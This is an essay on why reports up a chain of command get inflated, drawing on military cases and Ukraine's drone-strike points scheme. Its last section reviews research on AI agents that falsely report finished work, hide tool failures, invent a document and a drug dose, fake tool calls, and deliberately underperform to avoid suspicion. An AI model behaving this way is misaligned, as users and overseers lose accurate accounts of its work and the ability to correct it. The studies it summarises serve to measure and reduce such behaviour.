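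The result depends heavily on the multiplication. If the value were the total number of hours, the reward would raise it from 80 to 100 and be worthwhile. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in a case like the first one, where the job is worthless without the unmeasured task. More generally, they conclude that the harder it is to measure the other work competing for an employee's time, the weaker the reward for the measurable work should be. They warn that paying by the piece "may be especially dysfunctional in large hierarchies".

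Where possible, they would give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. That is hard with an infantry patrol, because the same soldiers meet both the guerrillas and the villagers.

South Vietnam's coastal patrols fit the theory closely. They went wherever they could search the most fishing boats, and an inspector would have found their figures correct. American commanders in Afghanistan who tried to spend their whole aid budget also fit the theory.

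US Army units skipped mandatory classes even though headquarters counted them, probably because a false certificate took less time than a class. This seems to contradict the idea that effort moves toward whatever is counted, but people have to do the counted work only if faking it is difficult or dangerous. An army that makes lying riskier without changing what it rewards may therefore get accurate reports while its units still do the wrong work.

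### Studies of managers and officials

Researchers have also studied upward communication directly, mostly outside armies. William Read's 1962 study of managers in American industrial companies compared subordinates' views of their own hardest problems with their superiors' views of those problems. Ambitious subordinates and their superiors agreed less, especially when the subordinates didn't trust their superiors. This suggests that ambitious subordinates were hiding their difficulties, although they and their superiors could have disagreed without either hiding anything.

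A decade later Athanassiades, like Downs, assumed that people distort reports for a reason. He treated distortion as a tool subordinates use to get what they need, and studied how it related to those needs.

*The Distortion of Upward Communication in Military Organizations* surveyed senior civilian employees of the US Army to see whether their inclination to distort bad news was related to their relationship with their superior or to three personality traits. It found only weak correlations and no conclusive link to any of the four. This seems to conflict with Read's finding about trust, but Read compared what two people believed, while the Army survey measured an inclination, which may not match what someone does when a bad report is due.

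Some bad information at the top may come from officials further down who report wrong figures in good faith because they don't know the true ones. In *Hierarchy and Information*, Rogger and Somani compared public officials' knowledge with objective data and found that 49 percent were wrong by at least half of the true figure. Briefings reduced the errors modestly, by a quarter of a standard deviation, and their effect depended on the organisation's incentives.

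Reitzig and Maciejovsky describe an economic argument that middle managers will pass doubtful matters to their superiors rather than withhold them, so that the superiors can catch what the managers might have missed. Hugh Thompson's complaint about My Lai went up the chain of command, but a superior's review is of little use if the superior has something to hide.

### Fear and loyalty in dictatorships

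The economist Kenneth Boulding said in 1966 that the larger and more authoritarian an organisation is, the more likely its leaders are to be "operating in purely imaginary worlds". The usual argument is that dictators punish people who bring bad news and promote people for loyalty, so subordinates tell them what they want to hear.

Part of this can be put as a calculation. Suppose an officer who admits failure suffers a penalty F, while one who lies suffers a penalty L, but only if someone finds out, which happens with probability p. Leaving conscience aside, lying pays when:

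p × L < F

If the penalty for failure is 10 and the penalty for being caught lying is 20, an officer gains by lying as long as the chance of exposure is below 50 percent. If the ruler raises the penalty for failure to 15, the officer gains by lying up to a 75 percent chance of exposure. A ruler who punishes bad news therefore weakens his own deterrent against lying. The Russian army reportedly removed one regiment commander for making no progress near Kupyansk and others for claiming progress they hadn't made, so an officer with an impossible deadline risks removal whether he admits failure or lies.

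But harshness alone doesn't determine whether an officer lies. If the same ruler also raises L to 30, the threshold returns to 50 percent. An American captain faces far milder penalties for reporting 85 percent compliance, but also milder ones for lying about it, so he may make the same choice as the Russian.

Dixit (2006) gives a different reason to expect trouble in dictatorships. Officials know things about their work that their ruler doesn't, and in Dixit's model the ruler must let them keep some benefit in return for the truth. Rulers who mainly want to enrich themselves are less willing to give up that benefit and accept worse public services instead. The idea that officials must be rewarded for honesty applies well to ghost soldiers, since an Afghan commander who profited from a false roll needed a strong incentive to submit a true one. But the Americans, who funded that army, tolerated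 the fraud for reasons unrelated to enriching themselves.

Dixit's argument is purely theoretical, but the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge compared actual armies in *The Dictator's Army* (2015). She argues that rulers who fear a coup promote loyal officers over able ones and limit how freely units can communicate, and that both practices make the army worse at fighting. North and South Vietnam were both dictatorships, but the North's leaders had less fear of a coup, and their army fought much better. On this view, the threat to the ruler matters more than whether he won an election. But Talmadge studies how well armies fight, and an army can fight badly for many reasons besides false reports.

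Many of the best-documented false reports come from democracies, including those about the body count, My Lai, the secret bombing of Cambodia and the Osprey squadron. Downs meant his theory to apply under any form of government, and every army is authoritarian on the inside. But a list of known cases can't show which kind of government produces more false reports, because democracies are far better at finding and publishing them. Ronald Ridenhour and Major Hal Knight, for example, could both write to officials in Washington. Democracies probably have a higher p in the formula, which should deter some lies but also expose more of the lies that are still told.

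### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that the others don't, and each has a case that it handles badly.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | A case that fits | A case that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding | The account of a single event changes further at every level | Civilian deaths at My Lai | Nine claims for one Dornier |
| Known bias | Readers discount the reports, which become vague or crowd at the top of the scale | US Army training certificates | The decision to fight on Leyte |
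| Yes-men | Reports change when the boss's opinion changes, in either direction | Estimates of enemy strength in 1967 | Advisers' ratings in Afghanistan |
| Unequal measurement | The work changes, and the reported figure passes an inspection | South Vietnam's coastal patrols | Invented counseling dates |
| Fear of punishment | Lies increase when failure becomes costlier relative to exposure | Russian claims of captured villages | RAF victory claims in 1940 |

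Some cases can be explained without these theories. The RAF pilots mostly made honest mistakes that nobody corrected, and a commander who collects a dead man's wages files a false report in order to steal.

Almost every explanation in the table could have contributed to the inflated body count in Vietnam, and the surviving totals don't show how much each one mattered. A historian could learn more by tracing reports of individual firefights from the company's radio log to the division's summary, or by checking whether a battalion's counts jumped when it got a new commander while the fighting stayed the same. A jump would suggest that the commander's demands affected the counts, but it wouldn't show whether his officers were afraid of him, hoping for promotion or guessing at what he believed.

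The causes of false Russian reports are even harder to separate. Commanders face deadlines, are rewarded for capturing villages, and have good reason to fear contradicting a president who has already announced the victory. All of these pressures encourage them to claim more territory than they have taken, and the reports passed between headquarters are secret.

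## Reporting systems that resist inflation

An army can make it riskier for officers to exaggerate or give them less reason to do it, but it can't remove all the pressure, because it will always set deadlines and promote some people over others.

### Audits

An auditor compares a report with the thing it describes, such as a patrol log, a row of trucks or the soldiers in a barracks. For an officer weighing the risk, honesty pays when:

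p × L > G

As before, p is the chance of exposure and L is the penalty for lying. G is the total gain from the lie, including any punishment the officer avoids.

Few headquarters can check every report, so auditors usually check a sample. Suppose 100 companies report that all their soldiers have taken a course, and ten of the reports are false. Suppose also that an inspector picks companies at random and always recognises a false report.

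| Companies inspected | Chance of finding at least one false report | Chance of catching any particular liar | Penalty needed to deter lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42% | 5% | Over 20 times the gain |
| 10 | 67% | 10% | Over 10 times |
| 20 | 90% | 20% | Over 5 times |
| 50 | 99.9% | 50% | Over twice |

If a share f of the reports is false, the probability that n inspections find at least one false report is roughly 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When 10 percent of reports are false, ten inspections give a probability of 65 percent. This is slightly below the exact figure in the table because the formula includes cases where the inspector visits the same company twice.

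A small audit is therefore much better at showing that a problem exists than at deterring anyone. Real inspectors also miss some false reports. If the inspector recognises only half of those he examines, ten inspections have a 41 percent chance of finding any, and the penalty must be more than 20 times the gain to deter false reporting.

Raising the penalty for false reports, which looks cheaper than hiring inspectors, can lower the chance of exposure. Suppose an officer gains 10 by lying, the penalty is 40 and the chance of exposure is 30 percent. The expected penalty is 12, so the officer is better off reporting honestly. The army then raises the penalty to 100. Sergeants who would have told an inspector about a false figure now keep quiet because they don't want to end their captain's career, and the colonel stops asking questions because a scandal would hurt him too. If the chance of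 exposure falls to 8 percent, the expected penalty drops to 8 and the officer is better off lying.

A heavy penalty also gives an officer who has already lied more reason to hide the lie. Russian commanders reportedly ordered assaults on positions they had falsely claimed to hold. Officers would be less tempted to order such assaults if they could correct a report within a day or two with little punishment.

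Audits work best on things that stay in place and that the auditor can reach. Captains in early modern Europe borrowed men to be counted on muster day, and American auditors in Afghanistan couldn't visit the police district with the most misleading rating because it was too dangerous. Audits also do little against gaming, because a gamed report still matches the log.

### Cameras and wrecks

In the Second World War, air forces fitted fighters with cameras that ran while the pilot was firing. The film could show whether he was hitting the target, but it usually ended before the other plane reached the ground, and it couldn't show whether someone else had already shot that plane down.

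From January 1943, the American bomber force in Britain used a stricter definition of a destroyed fighter. Gunners could claim one only on evidence such as its breaking up in the air or going down wrapped in flames. After the raid on Schweinfurt and Regensburg that August, they still claimed 288 fighters, while the Germans had lost fewer than 50. The rule excluded fighters that flew home smoking, but if ten gunners saw the same fighter explode, all ten claims met the standard.

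Counting wrecks removes duplicate claims, because ten claims for the same kill still leave only one wreck. It requires control of the ground afterwards, so the British could count German bombers that crashed in Kent but not those that fell in the Channel, and NATO had to wait for the war in Kosovo to end. The counters also need to have no stake in the result. The scientists at Mortain didn't depend on the pilots, but they worked for the army and were judging the air force. David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant, used photographs to carry out what was probably the cheapest check on false reporting in the Second World War.

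### Officers sent to look

A commander can also send someone to see what is happening. Napoleon used his aides for this. In 1944 and 1945, Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery sent young liaison officers by jeep to the fighting units and heard their accounts in the evening. The historian Martin van Creveld calls such an observer a "directed telescope".

The observer bypasses every level where a report might change and can notice things that no form covers. An officer who walks with a patrol will see if it turns back early, so direct observation is one of the few remedies that catch gaming.

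An observer sent by a commander sees only one place on one day. A unit that knows he is coming can prepare, as a Russian tank division did when it had banners hung over its decaying barracks, according to the builder who hung them. At Siversk, by contrast, superiors reportedly discovered the false advances because a senior visitor arrived unexpectedly. The observer also owes his job to the commander who sent him, so he may become a yes-man. And colonels who think headquarters is spying on them will tell it less.

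### Tests that the unit doesn't control

In January 1949 General Curtis LeMay, the new head of America's nuclear bomber force, ordered his crews to make a mock attack on Dayton, Ohio, at night and from high altitude. The crews had scored well in practice, but at comfortable altitudes and against targets that showed up clearly on radar. By LeMay's account, not one aircraft completed the mission as planned, and those that reached Dayton missed by about two miles on average. Nobody had to falsify the earlier scores to make them look good, because the practice had been much easier than a war. LeMay's command later regularly sent inspectors to a base without notice and ordered the bombers there to carry out their war plan.

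Since the early 1980s, the US Army has sent units to the National Training Center in the California desert to fight a resident opposing force. Lasers on weapons and sensors on soldiers and vehicles record who would have been hit, and observers from outside the unit follow it. The resident force fights there many times a year on ground it knows, and the visitors usually lose. A commander can find out in one morning that the unit is not trained in a task the commander had rated as trained.

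This is the best available check on the training scores that commanders give themselves. But a unit knows the date months ahead, so it can borrow soldiers and rehearse. Many participants also move to other jobs within a year. And because losing is normal, the result is hard to convert into a grade.

### Ways around the chain of command

Any soldier can complain to an inspector general without going through their superiors. Most military inspectors general still answer to a commander, so they are least useful when the complaint is about that commander. Since 1988, American law has forbidden reprisals against service members who complain to Congress or an inspector general. Reprisals are hard to prove, though, because a superior can write a lukewarm evaluation without mentioning the complaint.

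Several of the best-known exposures, including Ronald Ridenhour's letters about My Lai and the anonymous tape from the Osprey squadron, came from people who went outside the chain of command. People make such complaints when they think a false report is wrong, so complaints are unlikely to expose invented counseling dates, which most officers no longer regard as lies.

Aviation has a channel for reporting mistakes rather than misconduct. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but no system existed to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) invited pilots to report such incidents, but many didn't trust the agency that licenses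 and punishes them. In 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. It removes names before passing anything on, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Neither protection covers crimes or accidents.

In the formula, the waiver reduces the penalty for admitting a mistake almost to zero. But it lets some careless pilots escape punishment. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, since nobody knows how many pilots stay silent.

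### Figures that are hard to fake together

It is easier to invent one false number than several that are consistent with each other. The report of 128 dead but only three captured weapons at My Lai should have made the Americal Division's headquarters suspicious. A battalion that claims to have doubled its patrols should have used more fuel and radio batteries, and one with 600 soldiers on its payroll should eat about as much as another battalion of 600.

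Comparing two sets of records works best when different people keep them for different reasons, as a cook and a paymaster do. It takes little extra work because the records already exist. It fails when one officer controls both sets or, less obviously, when the second figure also becomes a target. The sergeant who complained about Operation Speedy Express said that his unit explained its missing weapons by reporting them as lost in canals. Afghanistan's biometric payroll was meant to provide such a cross-check, but nobody linked the two databases.

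### Asking for less, and separating lessons from promotion

Cutting requirements removes one reason to lie, but officers will still compete on the figures that remain.

In 2014 the US Air Force found that dozens of officers who operated nuclear missiles in Montana had cheated on their monthly tests or known about the cheating. The pass mark was 90 percent, and most of them could probably have passed honestly, but commanders used the scores to decide whom to promote, so officers felt they needed 100. The Air Force then made the tests pass or fail. Officers who could pass honestly no longer had a reason to inflate their scores, but those who might score below 90 still did.

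The US Army's after-action review goes further in separating lessons from performance evaluations. After an exercise, the participants discuss what they meant to do, what happened, why, and what to change. At the training centres, an outside observer leads the discussion and has the recorded data, so a platoon leader can't easily claim he was on a hill if the data show he was in the valley. Privates can contradict officers. For the review to work, participants must trust that what they admit won't appear in their evaluations, and they will lose that trust if it happens even once.

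This separation leaves the people who choose the next colonels with less information about the candidates. If they can't see the honest reviews, they will rely more on ratings that commanders have reason to inflate.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Honest error | Gaming | Falsification | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Partly | Rarely | Yes | Inspectors' time |
| Cameras and wreck counts | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Access to the site |
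| Officers sent to look | Yes | Often | Yes | Capable officers, and some trust |
| Outside tests | Yes | Often | Yes | Weeks of each unit's time and a large permanent staff |
| Complaint channels | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes | The complainant's career |
| Confidential safety reports | Yes | Rarely | Rarely | Some offences go unpunished |
| Cross-checks | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Little, if the records exist |
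| Fewer requirements | Rarely | Partly | Where demands are impossible | Some tasks go undone |
| After-action reviews | Yes | Partly | By removing a motive | Less information for promotions |

An army with little money should probably start by dropping requirements nobody can meet and comparing the records it already has. It could then focus its inspections on units whose figures contradict each other. Expensive tests make the most sense for claims that can't be checked any other way, especially a commander's statement that the unit is ready to fight.

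### Ukraine's points for drone strikes

Ukraine rewards its units for killing Russian soldiers and destroying their equipment, much as American commanders in Vietnam rewarded theirs for killing Viet Cong, but Ukraine requires video. The scheme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, began as a pilot in August 2024. Units upload footage to DELTA, the armed forces' battlefield software. If the strike passes a check, they receive points to spend on drones and other equipment in an online government shop. Units ordered $1 billion of equipment in the shop's first year (Laichter, 2026, *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones*), so a false claim can be valuable.

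The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026) reports that each claim needs at least two supporting videos. Typically the attacking drone films its approach until the picture cuts out, and a second drone films the result. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence says in *Record number of russian drones destroyed and increased maritime strikes* that the checkers work for a fund under the digital ministry. They are therefore outside the units' chain of command and don't receive any of the drones awarded for claims, although the government likes to publicise large totals.

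Those totals have grown quickly. *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* (Mills) reports that Ukraine confirmed nearly 820,000 hits in 2025. *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) gives about 105,800 for January 2026 and 257,264 for October, or about 8,300 a day in October. At three minutes each, reviewing one day's claims at the October rate would take 415 hours, or about 50 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

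A confirmed hit also does not prove that the target was destroyed. The scheme allows for this by awarding fewer points for damage. In 2025 a destroyed tank earned 40 points and a damaged one 20, according to BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*. The casualty figures combine the dead with the wounded. Emil Kastehelmi, an analyst, told The Washington Post that it was unclear whether some of the wounded return to the front. A soldier who did so could be counted twice.

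Other losses go unrecorded. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, says about 20 percent of hits go unconfirmed, for example when a building collapses on the soldiers inside.

### What the points lead units to do

The government changes point values to influence which targets its units attack. *Ukraine's drone war gets gamified* (Shevko, 2025) reports that an infantryman was originally worth 2 or 3 points, and that drone teams sometimes chased armoured vehicles while Russian infantry came dangerously close. The value of an infantryman rose to 6 points and then 12. By then a drone pilot was complaining that a skilled Russian drone operator was far more dangerous but worth only 3.2 points. In April 2026 the ministry made operators worth twice as much as infantrymen. On 4 December it announced that shooting down a jet-powered attack drone would earn five times as many points as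 shooting down an ordinary one.

Units do seem to respond to the rewards. Digital State UA's *Drone Bonus Program* reports that drones eliminated more than 18,000 Russian soldiers in September 2025, twice the figure for October 2024. The government says it doubled the reward for eliminating personnel in September 2025. But Ukraine had more drones by then and Russia was attacking with more small groups of infantry, so the higher reward can't explain the whole increase.

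Changing point values corrects a bad incentive only after somebody has noticed it, and some useful work earns no points. Crews who fly 10 or 15 kilometres behind the front often can't film the result, so those missions earn nothing. Shevko's sources also describe units that kept intelligence from their neighbours, or moved drones from quiet sectors to busy ones and left positions exposed. A soldier told the BBC that units spent too much time trying to claim each other's hits and deliberately struck vehicles that were already disabled. Video can't prevent units from claiming these repeat strikes, because the strikes are real. Al-Majdalani (2026) argues in *Gamified War in Ukraine* that a points system will produce such duplicate kills, but gives no count.

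Other commanders think the problem is small. Colonel Yuriy Fedorenko told Shevko that selfish commanders were a minority, and described two units that each urged the other to take credit for a vehicle. In *Ukrainian computer game-style drone attack system goes 'viral'*, the drone commander Andriy Poltoratskyi says the competition stops as soon as the Russians attack. Nobody has published a measurement that would settle the matter, such as a count of confirmed strikes that hit something another unit had already disabled.

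The scheme also can't verify attacks that a unit doesn't report. The Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One*, a legal analysis, points out that the wish for points may lead a unit to strike on incomplete intelligence, and that a unit may choose not to submit a questionable attack. Investigators may therefore never see video of a strike that killed a civilian.

### False claims through 2026

The best-documented case of inflation dates from December 2024, when one brigade claimed more destroyed targets than Ukraine's most famous drone units. Neighbouring units that knew the area doubted the claim. The journalist Yurii Butusov investigated, and his *Destruction rating* reports that the database listed single deaths several times, marked an undamaged armoured vehicle as destroyed, and included two four-man assault groups whose deaths the video didn't show. Control in Kyiv had weakened that month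 because it was unclear who ran the verification team.

Butusov describes these as errors and says the brigade had fought very well. It lost 300 points after a recheck, and neighbouring units could then see each other's reports. Sharing the reports was a good fix, since neighbours compete for the same drones and know the ground. But Butusov also warns that units that see each other's results may compete for targets.

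The checkers were still rejecting many claims in 2026. Brovdi said that in April they rejected 40 of every 100 targets submitted by some units, according to dev.ua's *There are units in which out of 100 targets submitted*. The article presents this as inflation, but a rejected claim may be a real hit that lacked a second video. Brovdi has put auditors in command posts to check claims before they go to Kyiv, and they can send a pilot back to look again. This should catch honest mistakes, but the auditors belong to the force being scored, so they are a poor substitute for the checkers in Kyiv.

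Ukrinform's *Russian propaganda spreads AI-generated fake investigation* reports that a Russian fake, made to look like the work of Ukrainian journalists, accused Ukrainian soldiers of uploading old or AI-generated videos. The fake is not evidence that Ukrainian units do this. But Russian units have altered videos with AI, which shows that it is possible, and a checker who wants to rule it out needs the drone's flight data as well as its footage.

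Pressure to raise the numbers is increasing. In January 2026 President Zelensky put the "optimal level" of Russian losses at about 50,000 a month, which would pass the crossover point by exceeding the reinforcements Russia could send. In May Brovdi proposed a "Standard 10", a target of ten confirmed hits on soldiers per crew per month. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Brovdi touts 'Standard 10' to boost Russian losses via drone crews* (2026) gives the average as about three, although Brovdi's own crews of the same type average 15.2. He said a crew could reach ten in any sector of the front.

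If he is wrong about that, crews in quiet sectors will be in much the same position as an American captain who has to fit 297 days of training into 256. A rise in the share of claims that Kyiv rejects would be an early warning of exaggeration. But the share could fall even if crews were exaggerating more, because the new auditors remove weak claims before Kyiv sees them.

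## AI agents that report work they have not done

Ukrainian drone crews have to send video of every strike they claim, but people who give a task to an AI agent often have little more than the agent's own account of what it did. Since late 2025, several research teams have compared such accounts with records of the agents' actions and found many reports of work the agents had not done.

### How an agent works and what its user sees

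Suppose a company asks an AI agent to review the 40 files of its payments program and say whether the program is ready to release. The AI model reads the request and chooses an action, such as opening a file. The software that runs the model carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model can draw on at its next step. The model then chooses another action, perhaps searching for something the first file mentioned. This can go on for hundreds of steps before the model writes a final report.

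The software usually keeps a record of every step, but reading it would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Many users therefore rely on the final report.

A false success report is an agent's statement that work is done when its own record shows that it isn't. For example, an agent asked to review 40 files might open only 25 and report that it had reviewed them all. If it reported reviewing 25, the work would be incomplete but the report would be true.

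Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, took the idea from research on employees who mislead their superiors, and expressed it as a formula:

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

Here g is the user's goal, R is the final report, and τ is the full record of what the agent did and saw. Φ is 1 if the agent is judged to have met the goal and 0 if not. The left side is larger only when the report looks like a success but the record shows a failure.

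The formula, read literally, also covers some honest mistakes. If a program passes every test the agent runs but still doesn't do what the user asked, the agent's report of success is wrong, but the agent had no evidence against it.

### Broken tools and missing files

Guo and colleagues gave 11 models 200 tasks that they couldn't complete as instructed. In some, the agent had to answer a question using a file it couldn't open. In others, it had to download and analyse a document but had no download tool. The instructions put no pressure on the agent to lie. The table shows how often the agents hid the problem.

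| Obstacle | What counted as hiding it | Average of 11 models | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken file-reading tool | Answering without mentioning the failure | 62.5% | 27.5%, 97.5% |
| File without the needed information | Answering without saying so | 76.4% | 55%, 90% |
| Unreadable file beside a similar, readable one | Using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5%, 90% |
| No download tool | Not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30%, 97.5% |
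| Nonexistent document | Not reporting the failed download | 60.7% | 0%, 82.5% |

When the document they were supposed to download didn't exist, the agents wrote a fake one and passed it off as the download in 45 percent of cases on average. In another task, an agent searched for the dose of the drug Xarelto. Its record reads "Dose found: None", but the agent then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

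The wording of the task strongly affected how often failures were hidden. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers dropped that requirement, the share of hidden failures fell from 87.5 to 47.5 percent for one DeepSeek model and from 95 to 72.5 percent for Kimi K2. A strict format may leave no place to report a failure, much as the form that analysts filled in after General Lavelle's raids had no box for radar. Telling agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped, but half of Kimi K2's failures stayed hidden.

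GPT-5 was both the judge in this experiment and one of the 11 models tested. As a test subject, it reported every missing document but hid 72.5 percent of the failures caused by a missing download tool. If it had judged itself leniently, its rate of hidden failures would probably be low in both cases. A better explanation for its good result on missing documents is that OpenAI had trained it to deceive users less, though that training evidently didn't carry over to every kind of failure.

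All 11 models now have successors. The experiment also can't show how agents behave when a task is possible but tedious.

### Reviews that stopped early

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested that in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with a set of tasks called OverclaimBench. They asked 12 models to review collections of files for five purposes, such as checking mathematical proofs or deciding whether a payments service was ready to release. Every tool worked, and each collection was small enough to fit in the models' context. In the prompt, they also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

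The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. By this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 reviews. Of those incomplete reviews, 80.4 percent (about 55 percent of all reviews) were misleading, because the agent claimed to have reviewed everything or didn't disclose the gap.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap out | Claimed a full review |
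|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |

Grok-4.6 rarely made a false claim, but it usually did not disclose that a review was incomplete. Counting only false statements would have made it look like the most honest of the 12 models. With omissions included, about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews were misleading.

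The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77 percent, but unlike the agents that made false claims, they told their users that somebody still needed to check the files.

Some agents can delegate parts of a job to subagents, which are further copies of a model that work separately and report back. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helped by running 1,200 more reviews with six models, requiring delegation in half and forbidding it in the other half. Agents covered every file more often when they delegated. But among the reviews that were still incomplete, delegation made misleading reports more common for the Claude models, while the rate for the GPT models stayed at or near 100 percent.

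A lead agent that delegates work is both a principal and an agent, like a battalion commander. It may see only a summary from a subagent that skipped the files. The lead agent's report is then false, but the evidence against it is in the subagent's record. Smyth and colleagues combined the two records, so their figures don't distinguish claims the lead agent invented from claims it passed on.

The 67.9 and 80.4 percent figures shouldn't be applied to agents' work in general. The researchers chose large and complicated collections, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks by trying them on Claude Opus. The measurements are fairly strong because a program used the tool records to determine which files each agent had touched. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, only had to classify each report as claiming full coverage, disclosing a gap or not mentioning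 it.

### Pressure, incentive, opportunity and conflict

People who study fraud often look for the circumstances that tempted the fraudster. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, applied this approach to AI agents. They wrote 1,532 tasks in two versions each, with the same facts, files and tools. One version made only routine demands. The other added one of four inducements:

- Pressure, such as an editor's warning that a missed deadline could lead to the agent's replacement.
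- An incentive, such as a better ranking.
- An opportunity, such as a system that accepts whatever review status the agent enters.
- A conflict between honest reporting and another demand.

The table gives the average share of tasks in which nine models behaved deceptively.

| Type of task | Routine version | With an inducement | Highest rate with an inducement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 10% | 51% | DeepSeek V4-Pro, 81% |
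| Coding | 10% | 37% | Claude Sonnet 5, 68% |
| Long tasks with new facts along the way | 31% | 87% | Grok 4.5, over 99% |

Good behaviour in the routine version did not reliably predict good behaviour in the other versions. Grok 4.5 deceived in only 3 percent of the routine versions of long tasks. In the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, while pressure produced the least in seven.

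Claude Opus 5 was the only model tested with added inducements. Its deception rate fell from 59 percent with an incentive alone to 19 percent with all four inducements, and it refused the task much more often. Its replies often included safety warnings, so the extra inducements may have made the problem easier to recognise.

Some of these tasks come close to ordering a false report. In one, a department asks for an assessment but requires the agent to keep the original conclusion and not reopen the review. An agent that complies may be following instructions, as officers in Saigon did in 1967 when General Davidson told them which figures headquarters would accept. The coding tasks also count agents that exploit the tests instead of solving the problem, but exploiting tests is closer to gaming a measure than to falsifying a report.

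Claude Fable 5 judged the results. On a sample of 100, its verdicts matched those of human volunteers 97 percent of the time, and most of the disagreements arose because it was more sensitive to subtle concealment. Human judges might therefore have found slightly lower rates, but this can't explain a rise from 10 to 51 percent.

### Complaints from real coding sessions

These experiments show what agents do in situations that researchers designed. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 real coding sessions, most from logs that developers had put online. They used an AI model to find episodes where a developer objected to something the agent had done.

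It found 16,118 such episodes. In 22.58 percent of them, or about 3,640, an agent misreported its own work. Typically, the agent said that a test or an upload had succeeded, and the developer's next message showed that it hadn't. Two people checked 200 of the episodes and judged 93 percent to be genuine.

The 23 percent figure is a share of complaints, and one coding session can contain several, so it is not the share of sessions that contain a false report. The method misses any false report that the developer believed or worked around without complaining, which probably includes the most harmful ones. It also counts false reports from agents that were simply mistaken.

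Misreporting made up a growing share of the complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. But complaints of all kinds were becoming less frequent, so its share may have grown only because agents' other faults were declining faster.

### Mistake, false report or deceit

An agent can wrongly report success because it misjudged the result. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot. When an agent finished, it had to say whether it had succeeded, and a hidden program rather than an AI judge then checked what had physically happened. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 20 of its 75 attempts and claimed success in three of those 20. Claude Opus 5 claimed success in 13 of 38 failed attempts with one set of supporting software and in 11 of 41 with another.

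The agents had to judge their success mainly from camera images and robot feedback. Some of the wrong claims could be honest errors, like those of the RAF pilots who thought a smoking bomber was about to crash. Such claims satisfy Guo and colleagues' formula, but they aren't necessarily false success reports.

An agent can also do poor work without making a false report. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then tested the results on cases the builders hadn't seen. Agents built from scratch averaged only 11 out of 100. Of the 42 final reports on this work, 6 claimed something that the builder's own records contradicted, as did 3 of 19 reports on agents that the builders had tried to improve. The builders had seen only a couple of sample cases, so many of them may not have known how badly their agents would do.

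The published rates differ so much partly because they measure different things. Wang and colleagues found 9 contradicted reports among all 61 they checked. Smyth and colleagues' 80.4 percent covers only reviews already known to be incomplete, and it includes omissions.

Deceit is harder to establish because, as in American military law, it requires both knowledge and intent. An AI agent's record can provide evidence of something close to knowledge. If the agent reports a dose after the search result "Dose found: None" has appeared in its context, it had the information it needed to report truthfully. But the record may not show why it didn't. The agent may have written the kind of ending that usually follows such a task, without anything like a plan to mislead.

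Smyth and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving intent out of their definition. Xu and colleagues define deception as "goal-directed", which sounds closer to intent, but their judge still has to infer the goal from what the agent wrote and did.

In a few cases the evidence of concealment is stronger. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos describes a model that got unauthorised access to the answers to a test. The model then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

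Smyth and colleagues cite another case, in which OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. Some of the agents expected a grader to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 records contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. In both cases the agents were trying to deceive whoever might check the work. An agent that skips 15 files and claims to have read them may not have the same motive, but the faked calls show that a record isn't always reliable evidence.

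### Training that rewards the appearance of success

Developers train agents partly through reinforcement learning. The agent attempts many tasks, a grader (usually a program or another AI model) scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more likely. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a convincing false report of it, training rewards both.

Suppose a grader gives 1 point to a report that claims complete work and 0.6 to an honest report of partial work. It checks the full record for a share q of the attempts and gives 0 to any false claim it finds. A false claim then earns 1 − q on average, so training favours it over an honest partial report when:

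1 − q > 0.6

Training rewards an AI agent for false reports whenever the grader checks fewer than 40 percent of the records, even though nobody meant it to. An officer who must either admit a failure or risk being caught in a lie faces a similar calculation. The agent doesn't need to make this calculation, because training adjusts its behaviour as if it had.

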